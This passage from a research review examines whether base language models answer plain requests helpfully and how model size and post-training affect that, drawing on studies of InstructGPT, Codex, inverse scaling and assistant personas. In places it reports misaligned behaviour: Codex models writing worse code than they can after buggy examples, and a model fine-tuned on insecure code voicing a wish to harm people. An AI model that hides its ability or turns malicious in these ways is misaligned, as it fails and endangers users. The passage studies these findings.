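That conclusion is too general to rest on a note on method about one small model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen2.5-Math models still averaged 24.2% and 26.5% on the mathematics problems when given chat markers. They did worse than with no template, but a model writing gibberish would not have solved a quarter of the problems. The effect presumably depends on whether the pretraining data included the markers, for instance in conversations that the developers added.

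Chat markers also make it hard to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined whether post-training had created the Qwen3 model's tendency to turn philosophical when asked open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's responses and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. But only the post-trained model's prompts had chat markers, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that the format may account for some of the difference. Using the markers for both models would have been no fairer, since the base model couldn't interpret them. They suggest giving the base model a few examples in a matching format instead, though this would no longer show its default behaviour.

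### When a wrong answer is not an attempt

In a position paper on reasoning research, Chan and colleagues note that many studies give base models logic or mathematics questions and treat each wrong answer as a failure of reasoning. They object that the model may not have been producing an answer at all, and call this ambiguity the "instruction-following confound". They compare the practice to testing how well a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones identifies patients' sex. If it does worse with older patients, that is no evidence of how a program trained to identify sex would perform.

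Standard scoring methods make the problem worse. A typical program scores only the first letter the model writes after "Answer:", so it would count a textbook-style demonstration of a mistake as an ordinary wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on 13 base models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. In the other version, the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", and it does not follow that Ann had lunch. They produced 7,600 prompts of each type by varying the names and activities. Most of the models usually completed both types by repeating the name that had appeared only once and the words that had followed it, which happens to give a valid conclusion only in the first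 type.

The experiment is good evidence that a valid conclusion can come from a simple pattern in the wording. It is weaker evidence that the models were not trying to reason, because people make the same mistake, and a failed attempt at reasoning would produce the same words. Chan and colleagues did not test post-trained models this way, so we don't know whether instruction tuning would have changed the result. One small Gemma model gave the invalid conclusion less often. They found that it was mostly writing garbled versions of the expected sentence, and counted this as further support for their view. They may be right about that model, but it is unclear what result they would have counted against their view.

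They address several objections. One is that examples in the prompt could make it clear that the task is to answer correctly. They accept this in theory but reply that a model may copy only the examples' format or how often each answer appears in them. Another is that many pretraining corpora now contain instructions and worked solutions, which blurs the line between base and post-trained models. They agree, but reply that developers deliberately select for successful responses only in post-training. They also accept that a base model's benchmark score is a useful forecast of its score after post-training, but say that when the score rises, it is difficult to tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from following the instruction.

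They recommend studying reasoning in post-trained models. This is sensible for research on reasoning, but it can't show whether base models help by default. A test of that should measure whether the model attempts the task, and record this separately from whether the answer is right.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that a base model can answer every question and still get most of them wrong. In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model had to start its response to each of 500 mathematics problems with a set word. When the word was "Answer", every response contained an answer line, but half the responses were no more than about five tokens long, and only 17.2% were correct. When the word was "Okay", the model typically wrote hundreds of tokens or more, and its most common result was a correct answer. The "Answer" responses would get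 full marks on a test that counted attempts, but they would make the model look poor at mathematics on a test that counted correct answers.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure helpfulness by default, a researcher should give every model the same plain request, without a template, examples or the first word of a response. The requests should be varied. A competition problem that begins "Find the least positive integer" often appears on a page with its solution, so a model might answer it far more reliably than a question about bread. Han's 300 requests are closer to what people ask an assistant, and Liu and colleagues' judging method would work on them too.

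The method of choosing tokens also has to be the same. Suppose a model would answer a question in 25% of its samples and write a list of further questions in 50%. With greedy decoding, it might write the list every time, for an answer rate of 0%. If a cue raised the share of answers to 80%, greedy decoding might give 100%. Sampling several times per request from the model's own probabilities would come much closer to the true rates in both cases. Han's setting lies between these methods because it sampled responses but raised the probabilities of already likely tokens.

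A rule for stopping is just as important. If the program cuts the output off at the next "Question:", a model that answers and then invents another question looks the same as one that answers and stops. Without the cut, a judge might mark down a good answer for the pages of text after it. One solution is to judge whether the first part of the response attempts the task, and to record separately whether the model stopped.

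The judge's labels also need checking. Liu and colleagues told their judge to ignore accuracy, but the same instructions listed "hallucinations" among the signs that a response was not an attempt, so it may have rejected some answers for being made up. They also used GPT-4o-mini to look for self-reflection in the models' responses. They found that it could misclassify responses, especially long and complex ones, and they compared its labels with a keyword search. They describe no such check for the answering rate. People could label a few hundred of the responses without knowing which model wrote them, to estimate how often the judge was right.

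When comparing base models of different sizes, the hardest factor to control is what the question resembles in each model's training data. The same bare question could match a familiar exercise format in one model's data and the start of a forum thread in another's. A test of size therefore needs models of the same design, trained on the same text in the same order.

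## How behaviour changes with model size

The GPT-3 models share a design and differ mainly in their number of parameters, so they offer a fairer test of size than most models do. Ouyang and colleagues took three of them, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and trained each one further to make an InstructGPT model. They could then compare the effect of making GPT-3 about 135 times larger with the effect of this further training.

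### GPT-3 against InstructGPT

The contractors who supplied the training responses and rankings also did the main evaluation. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no prompts to training. Ouyang and colleagues measured each model's win rate against the largest GPT-3 after instruction tuning alone, which they chose as the reference because it performed near the middle of the group.

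Plain GPT-3 did worst. Placing examples of instruction following before the request improved it, instruction tuning improved it more, and RLHF produced the best models. At 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the examples 71 ± 4% of the time. To find good examples, two of the researchers each spent an hour searching, and the team kept the set that scored best with the reward model.

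Human raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, to check whether the first group preferred InstructGPT because it had been trained to please them. The second group preferred it at about the same rate. People still disagreed a good deal about individual outputs. Pairs of contractors from the original group agreed about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons.

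A more serious objection is that most of the prompts came from customers of early versions of InstructGPT, who were used to typing plain instructions. Customers of the original GPT-3 had learned to write differently, for instance by starting a story for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. InstructGPT's advantage therefore did not come only from the way its own customers wrote.

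The second test resolves the objection, but it is weaker evidence about whether GPT-3 helps by default, because a prompt written for GPT-3 already contains the cues it needs. The first test is closer to a plain request, though its win rates depend on the quality of the outputs as well as on whether the model attempted the task. The contractors also recorded whether each output failed to follow the instruction altogether, and GPT-3 failed more often than InstructGPT. But the main comparison pools the three model sizes, so it can't show whether larger versions of GPT-3 failed less often.

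The published samples give some idea of how often the largest GPT-3 attempted a task. Ouyang and colleagues printed its responses to five contractor-written requests, which they had picked from 15 to show a range of tasks. GPT-3 attempted two of them, answering three questions about a news article and explaining why stress causes a lump in the chest. Asked for two bullet points about an article on unemployment, it wrote more of the article. Given a definition of "serendipity" and told to use the word in a sentence, it wrote new definitions, each followed by the same instruction. Given a recipe and asked for a shopping list, it wrote the recipe's next step. InstructGPT attempted all five, though it too began the shopping list with the baking instructions.

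Another prompt, which has a reported success rate, asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for. GPT-3 answered the question about half the time, though in the printed sample it produced four multiple-choice options instead. The numbers are only a rough guide because they come from a handful of chosen prompts, but they show that 175 billion parameters were not enough to make GPT-3 answer plain requests reliably.

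### What plain GPT-3 gained from size

Size did improve GPT-3 in other ways, some of which look like steps towards helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues also ran all three sizes on standard language tests, once with only an instruction or question and once with solved examples before it. The table shows plain GPT-3's scores on five of the tests.

| Test | Instruction only: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | With examples: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
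|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (% correct) | 59.2 | 61.6 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Whether a conclusion follows from a passage (% correct) | 52.7 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 58.5 | 68.2 | 61.4 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage (overlap with reference answer) | 17.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
| Questions with answers in a passage (overlap with reference answer) | 52.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 58.9 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
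| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | 30.7 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 31.4 | 35.5 | 39.9 |

The first row is the best evidence here for the assumption that making a model larger makes it helpful. With 15 examples in the prompt, the smallest model labelled 84.2% of the reviews correctly, so it could do the task. Given only the instruction to label each review positive or negative, it got 59.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The largest model scored 94.4% with examples and 89.8% without, so the gap between what the model could do and what it did when instructed shrank from 25 percentage points to 4.6.

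However, the prompt ended with the word "Label:", and the scoring program compared only the probabilities of the two allowed labels, so GPT-3 could not write another review or a list of exercises instead. The result therefore shows that a larger base model makes better use of an instruction when the format ensures that an answer comes next. The other rows show less of this effect. Scores with examples mostly rose with size, which is what people usually mean when they say that few-shot learning improves with scale. But on the reasoning questions, adding examples raised the score by 7.8 points for the smallest model, 10.1 for the middle one and 7.7 for the largest, so examples helped the largest model about as much as the smallest.

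Ouyang and colleagues tested obedience more directly by giving the models the beginnings of sentences, preceded by one of two instructions. One asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion, and the other for maximally biased and offensive language. An automatic tool then scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. A model that ignored the instructions would score the same under both, so the difference between the scores measures how much the instructions mattered, even though most users don't want offensive text. For plain GPT-3, the difference was 0.039 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.029 at 6 billion and 0.052 at 175 billion. For InstructGPT at the same sizes, it was 0.084, 0.308 and 0.204. Making GPT-3 135 times larger increased the difference by about a third, while post-training the 6-billion-parameter model increased it about tenfold.

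Size may also determine whether a model benefits from a long description of how to behave. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt about a helpful assistant lowered the coding scores of their smaller models but raised those of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

### Code that contains mistakes

A larger model also picks up cues that the user would rather it ignored. The best-known demonstration comes from Codex, a set of models that OpenAI made by training GPT models further on public GitHub code. This training was still next-token prediction, and the models tested had no RLHF.

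In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested models on 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and automatic tests of the solution. For 30 of the problems, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single mistyped character. The buggy code usually ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. They built three kinds of prompt. One put three other problems with correct solutions before the new problem, another put three with buggy solutions before it, and the third gave only the new problem.

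The models wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment to the prompt that instructed the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap. The models also wrote significantly worse code with no earlier solutions than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues called this a failure of alignment rather than of ability. By their definition, a model is capable of a task if some prompt, or fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, would get it to do the task. A model is misaligned with the user's intent if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, and is capable both of producing the preferred output and of telling apart the situations in which the user wants each. The code that the models wrote after correct examples showed that they could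 produce the preferred output. As for telling the situations apart, the researchers assumed, reasonably but without testing it, that they could easily fine-tune a model to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

They also considered a rival explanation, that the buggy prompts were unusual enough to confuse the models and leave them unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that programmers often make. On their account, the models were doing what they were pretrained to do. A file with three faulty functions probably has a careless author, so the fourth is more likely than usual to be faulty too. A larger model should detect this more reliably, which would explain why the gap grew.

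Larger models can be more useful even when the gap grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40% and 30%. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, but a user with buggy code is still much better off with the large model. McKenzie and colleagues note that the Codex results had this form, with performance on buggy prompts still rising with size. The larger models had more ability that they did not use. Chen and colleagues expected this problem to persist, and possibly get worse, with more data, parameters and training time.

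A later paper, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), describes a harder task, in which the model has to continue a half-written function that already contains a possible mistake. On problems adapted from the same test set, 41.1% to 54.9% of functions passed on the first attempt when the code was clean, but only 0.5% to 3.1% passed when it contained the mistake. When the models wrote the function from scratch instead, 3.9% to 9.3% passed. Sometimes the models continued the buggy code exactly as they had continued the clean code. In other cases they changed their output but still failed to work around the mistake, perhaps because good code rarely contains such workarounds. Both patterns could occur without the model imitating a careless programmer, so confusion may explain more of the failures on buggy code than Chen and colleagues supposed, at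 least in this harder task.

The growth with size has not appeared everywhere either. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) compares how often code models reproduce known bugs with how often they reproduce the fixes. Three sizes of the StarCoder2 model, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, favoured bugs at similar rates. Their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall, yet the models wrote the buggy version much more often. Real models therefore do not always match the frequencies in their training data, and here the mismatch made them less helpful.

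### False answers and inverse scaling

Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided an early example, using 817 questions that people often get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Among the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, an open family similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. A person who took the test gave true answers 94% of the time. Larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between written answers, though no model did significantly better than guessing on this version of the test.

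The training objective again explains this result, because misconceptions are common in the corpus and a larger model learns them better. The test counts a reply as truthful if it contains nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts, and an irrelevant reply can too. Lin, Hilton and Evans therefore scored informativeness separately, and the larger models were more informative. They attempted more answers, and more of those answers were false. Since an attempt counts as help even when it is wrong, this part of the result favours the larger models. The prompts normally included several earlier questions with answers, so the test does not show how the models would respond to a question on its own.

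Ouyang and colleagues ran the same test on their GPT-3 models, with six solved questions in each prompt and an automatic judge. Truthfulness did not fall steadily with size; it was 31.2% for the smallest model, 22.0% for the middle one and 28.4% for the largest. They then added an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This raised truthfulness by 2.3 points for the smallest model, 12.8 for the middle one and 15.4 for the largest. The largest model's share of answers that were both true and informative fell slightly, from 25.1% to 24.2%, so its improvement came from replies that gave no information, in line with the instruction. The larger base models responded more to the instruction, but in a prompt that already called for answers.

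Post-training reversed the trend. Without the extra instruction, InstructGPT's truthfulness rose with size, from 29.7% to 47.6% and then 71.2%. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model it came from, while the largest was truthful two and a half times as often as its GPT-3 counterpart. The effect of post-training can therefore depend on model size, and a trend among base models may not hold for the assistants made from them.

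McKenzie and colleagues found more cases of inverse scaling through their public contest. They tested models that differed in training compute by a factor of about 100,000. Most were base models, including GPT-2, GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a series from Anthropic. They also tested post-trained models, including a version of GPT-4, but did not put the prompts into the dialogue format that Anthropic's post-trained models expected.

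"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" groups 11 prize-winning tasks, on which larger models tended to do worse, by likely cause. In some, the prompt conflicts with text that the model has learned well. One task asks for a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently, and another redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value. Larger models tended to fall back on what they had learned. On another task, which tests a form of logical inference, models seem to reproduce errors that are common in human writing. Other tasks contain an easier task that the model can mistake for the real one. For example, when a quiz question has "not" added after "is", the model can answer the question as if "not" weren't there. In the remaining tasks, the solved examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In one, every example of a good bet also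 pays off, so the model may learn to judge a bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

These tasks are good evidence that a larger model doesn't always follow its prompt more closely, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because the contest paid people to find exceptions. Entrants also had to show the trend on GPT-3 before submitting, although McKenzie and colleagues then checked it on models the entrants could not use. Researchers found the later recoveries at larger sizes, which they call U-shaped scaling, in tests on Google's PaLM models. These failures also have a different cause from GPT-3's when it answered a request to explain the moon landing with a list of further requests, because that request doesn't conflict with any famous quotation.

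More recent work has found the same growing reliance on learned facts in a setting where it can be an advantage. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would adopt a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, by giving them the statement and then asking two yes-or-no questions. The tests covered 3,462 facts and varied the wording in 19 ways, from a confident assertion to a rumour. The 18 models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, ranged from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and included a base and a post-trained version at each size.

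In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models adopted the false statement less often. The post-trained Qwen models adopted it at a high rate whatever their size. Base models usually adopted it at least as often as their post-trained versions, but the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so 18.1 points more often than its base. Du and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning reduces the rate because it teaches models to attend to instructions in the prompt, but such training would more naturally lead models to accept what the prompt says. They more plausibly attribute the effect of size to larger models storing more knowledge and so holding it more firmly.

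Whether this makes a larger model more helpful depends on how the user words the prompt. If a user writes "My brother believes the capital of France is London", a model that keeps to the facts is more helpful, but a user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" wants the model to accept the premise. Du and colleagues discarded every response other than yes or no, so their results cover only the cases in which a model answered the question.

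### Larger base models as predictors of people

If pretraining makes a model imitate human writers, a larger base model should also be better at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Players divided a sum of money, decided as buyers whether to trust a seller, haggled over a price, or chose whether to cooperate.

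Each prompt gave the rules and the history so far, then broke off where the person's decision belonged. The researchers read off the probabilities of the possible decisions. In a game with two options, the predicted chance of acceptance was

p(accept) ÷ [p(accept) + p(reject)].

The base model's predictions correlated better with what people had done in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. The chat format did not explain this, because base models still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or both received the chat template.

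The base models' advantage tended to grow with size. In the bargaining game, the base model's correlation was typically 0.22 higher than its post-trained partner's among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and 0.36 higher among those with at least 14 billion. The difference rose from 0.35 to 0.43 in the price negotiations and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the cooperation games. These differences don't show how much of the growth came from better base models and how much from post-trained models that had moved further from human behaviour. The size groups also contain different model families.

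Shapira and colleagues explain the advantage with a standard result about RLHF. When training maximises a reward r but also penalises distance from the original model, the ideal solution is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability for a response x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives equal probability to a friendly move and a vengeful one, and the reward is one unit higher for the friendly move. With β at 0.5, the friendly move becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. People who rate responses tend to approve of friendliness, but people in long games often bluff or take revenge, and the post-trained model now underestimates how often they do.

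Post-trained models did better where people's behaviour was closer to what textbooks recommend. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in the longer bargaining games, they won 61 comparisons to 32 on the first round, when players had no history to react to. These results make it unlikely that post-training had simply damaged the models.

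The experiment supports the view that a larger base model is better at imitating people, including the ways they are unhelpful to one another. The prompts ended with the opening of a structured record whose next entry had to be the decision. When the researchers replaced this with a looser ending, the total probability that base models gave to the allowed decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. The models could predict the person's decision well, but without a strong cue their default was mostly to continue the text in some other way. Shapira and colleagues tested models from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and leave open whether the pattern holds at much larger sizes.

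### Size after post-training

The clearest evidence that larger models follow instructions better comes from models that have already had post-training. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tests models on familiar classification tasks but changes the words they must answer with. A natural instruction might say to label a favourable film review "positive". A neutral one would use an unrelated word, such as "foo", and an unnatural one would reverse the labels, making the same review "negative". Because the task is otherwise the same, a model that follows the instruction should do equally well in all three versions.

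One study tested four families of instruction-tuned models on nine datasets. Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral instructions, and the strongest models did almost equally well with both. Unnatural instructions, which reversed the labels, produced no consistent trend. The Flan-T5 models got worse with size and then better, and the larger OPT-IML model did worse than the smaller one. Both families scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were often giving the usual label despite the instruction. OpenAI's models improved with size, but GPT-4 still scored 15.7 points lower on unnatural instructions than on natural ones.

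Newer models show a much stronger trend. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five post-trained Qwen3.5 models on instructions that conflict with the usual form of a task. The model had to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. To separate obedience from ability, they looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, and counted how often it gave the same answer under the conflicting one. The table shows this failure rate for five of their nine sets of questions, as a percentage averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

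| Parameters | School reading tests | School science | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

On the reading tests, the smallest model almost always ignored the unusual instruction and the largest almost always followed it, but results did not improve steadily with size. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model on both sentiment tasks, and the largest model did worse than the second largest on arithmetic. Results for the middle sizes also depended heavily on wording. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the standard deviation across the three wordings was 47 points. The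 smallest model's arithmetic figure is also unreliable because it solved only about 16 of the 180 problems to begin with.

Farajidizaji and Raina held the model family and the post-training method fixed, so size is the most likely cause of the improvement. But every model in the comparison had learned to follow instructions during post-training, as had every model that Li and colleagues tested. Larger base models may already follow instructions more, or larger models may learn more from the same post-training. Running the same test on the base versions would help separate these explanations. On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the program also limited the choice to the permitted answers, so even a base model would have had to give one.

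GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the company attributed much of its improvement to a large increase in pretraining. But the announcement also described an increase in post-training, and the system card listed supervised fine-tuning and RLHF among the training methods. OpenAI did not release the base model, so GPT-4.5's answers can't show how the extra pretraining alone would have changed its response to a plain request.

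## What a base model already knows about helpful speakers

The best argument for the assumption is that a base model trained on millions of patient explanations may already contain a detailed representation of a helpful speaker, regardless of what it writes after a bare question. Several research groups have looked for this representation by examining base models' internal activity and by comparing their predictions with those of post-trained models.

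### One predictor, many speakers

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a text predictor has to keep track of what characters want and believe, much as a novelist does. In one of their examples, a story from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

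Marks and colleagues call the speakers that a model can write as "personas". They argue that pretraining teaches a model to write as many personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous essayists janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025), and Shanahan and colleagues (2023).

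This view helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained an assistant to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training seems to have changed what kind of character the model was writing. Experiments on the model's internal activity also support this view. Researchers can make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive by adding to its computations the patterns of activity that accompany sarcasm or secrecy in human-written text.

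Most, but not all, of an assistant comes from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons in which some internal features appeared only in post-trained models. These features were under 1% of the total in one case, and many of them concern refusals or the chat template. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make it look as if more carries over than does.

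### Knowing a speaker and writing as one

A formula from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, separates two things that the argument for the assumption runs together. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the state of the person speaking, including their personality, goals and beliefs. The probability of u in human conversation is then

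p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The sum for the invented corpus also applies here, with z now standing for a speaker instead of a kind of document. What a base model knows about a helpful expert is part of the first factor, p(u | c, z). How often it writes as that expert depends on the second factor, p(z | c).

Anthropic writes in its summary of persona selection that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default". That may well be right, but a speaker can be human-like without being helpful, like a forum member who answers a baking question by saying they gave up and bought a loaf.

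Kang and colleagues tested how well base models cover the range of human speakers. They had seven base models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, along with their instruction-tuned versions, predict people's next turns in five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and dialogues about practical tasks. If a model matches the distribution of human turns, real turns should be about as probable under the model as its own samples. This was nearly true of the base models, but the instruction-tuned models assigned high probability to their own output and much less to what people had written.

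The result fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that base models predict people's moves in games better than post-trained models do. It suggests that a base model can imitate many speakers besides the helpful expert, many of them vague, stubborn or off topic. It doesn't show how often the expert would answer a plain request, because every prompt in the test was a conversation in which a person spoke next.

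### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant in a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They began with post-trained models. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Each model then answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second model discarded the responses that did not express the role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining responses, and they did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. The axis is the difference

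Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average over all fully played roles.

Steering means adding a multiple of this difference to a model's activations while it writes. Steering post-trained models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to be someone else, with a human name and a career.

The developers of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B have also released the base models. Lu and colleagues computed the axis in the post-trained version of each model and used it to steer the base version. They gave the base models the first words of a self-description to complete and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled the completions.

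| Openings | Labels | Change when steered towards the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to" | Mental health, coaching, religious, professional, creative or technical, medical, education or research, personal relationships, service work, other | More supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants; fewer religious or spiritual purposes |
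| "I would describe myself as", "People would say I am" | Agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness, neuroticism, introversion, confidence, physicality, identity, other | More agreeable traits, such as kind and helpful; less extraversion and neuroticism in Gemma, less openness in Llama |

Lu and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in a chart, and they call only the fall in religious purposes significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. They conclude that the axis comes mostly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

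A second test supports these findings for Gemma. It ran the post-trained model's responses through the base model and looked for the main ways in which the activations differed between roles. These were nearly the same as in the post-trained model, with bards and bohemians at one end of the leading dimension and engineers at the other. But the base model was only reading text that the post-trained model had already written in character, so it could distinguish a bard from an engineer without having any tendency to write as either.

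The evidence from Llama 3.1 70B is weaker. Its leading dimension did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and steering the base model along it gave ambiguous results. The steering experiments showed only that a direction taken from a post-trained model has a related effect in its base model, so Marks and colleagues overstate the result when they say that "the same axis exists" in the base models.

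The openings further limit what the result shows. A therapist or consultant might begin a page about their practice with "My job is to", and a base model that completes it that way is describing help without giving any. The openings also establish that someone is about to talk about themselves, which a bare question does not. The shift happened only because the researchers added something to the activations. Without that addition, the same models wrote as a wider mix of people, including more with a religious calling.

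### Pushing a base model into answering

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal experiment that goes beyond self-descriptions. The experiment kept all of Qwen3-4B-Base's parameters fixed and trained only steering vectors to add at each layer. The vectors contained 92,000 to 276,000 numbers, at most about 0.007% of the model's parameter count. The training data came from an instruction-tuning collection, and most runs used 1,250 to 20,000 samples.

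With the vectors added, the base model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and often ended its turn properly. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it on 25 short conversational tasks, and the best versions scored close to Qwen's post-trained model. They did worst at ending their turns, and one of the better versions lasted six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages too. The scores didn't always match the author's own impression of the vectors.

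The trained vectors are such a small addition that they could hardly have taught the model what good answers contain. The model has only 4 billion parameters, but it must already have contained most of that knowledge. The paper's title is misleading, though, because training vectors on conversations between users and assistants is a light form of post-training, and the base model behaved differently without them. The experiment supports the claim that a base model can help, but it is evidence against the claim that this one would have helped as reliably without the vectors.

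### What the user will say next

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 expects the user to type. They shouldn't if the Assistant is a character that speaks only on its own turn. In the prompt, a user says they will flip a coin and request a dice probability calculation if it lands heads or a plan to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the prompt, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

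Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks gave 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin, so that a liking for the word "heads" would cancel out. The bias is

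bias = P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome),

which is zero for a fair coin. Base models stayed near zero at every size, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Among six post-trained models that Nguyen examined more closely, the bias ran from 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B. That means they gave the harmless outcome a 54% and an 83% chance respectively. The bias generally grew with size within a family, although the post-trained Gemma with 4 billion parameters leaned slightly towards harm. Size therefore made a considerable difference after post-training and almost none before it.

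Nguyen could also tell when the change occurred in OLMo 3.1 32B, because its developers released a model from each training stage. The bias barely changed during instruction tuning, then rose sharply during the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. A related model built for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, whereas the first model's pairs compared chat responses.

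Neither kind of training targets the user's words, so post-trained models do not seem to be simply neutral predictors with one character added. Nguyen suggests that the Assistant's traits may have spread to the model's representation of other speakers, or that post-training may have given preferences to the predictor as a whole. The results are consistent with both explanations.

The base models' results, however, are consistent with this picture, because a neutral predictor should expect the coin to be fair. The test also covers only one part of an assistant's character, the preference for harmless tasks, and a model can lack that preference and still answer questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model showed hardly any bias on this test, yet it attempted every mathematics problem that Liu and colleagues gave it.

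### Claims and objections

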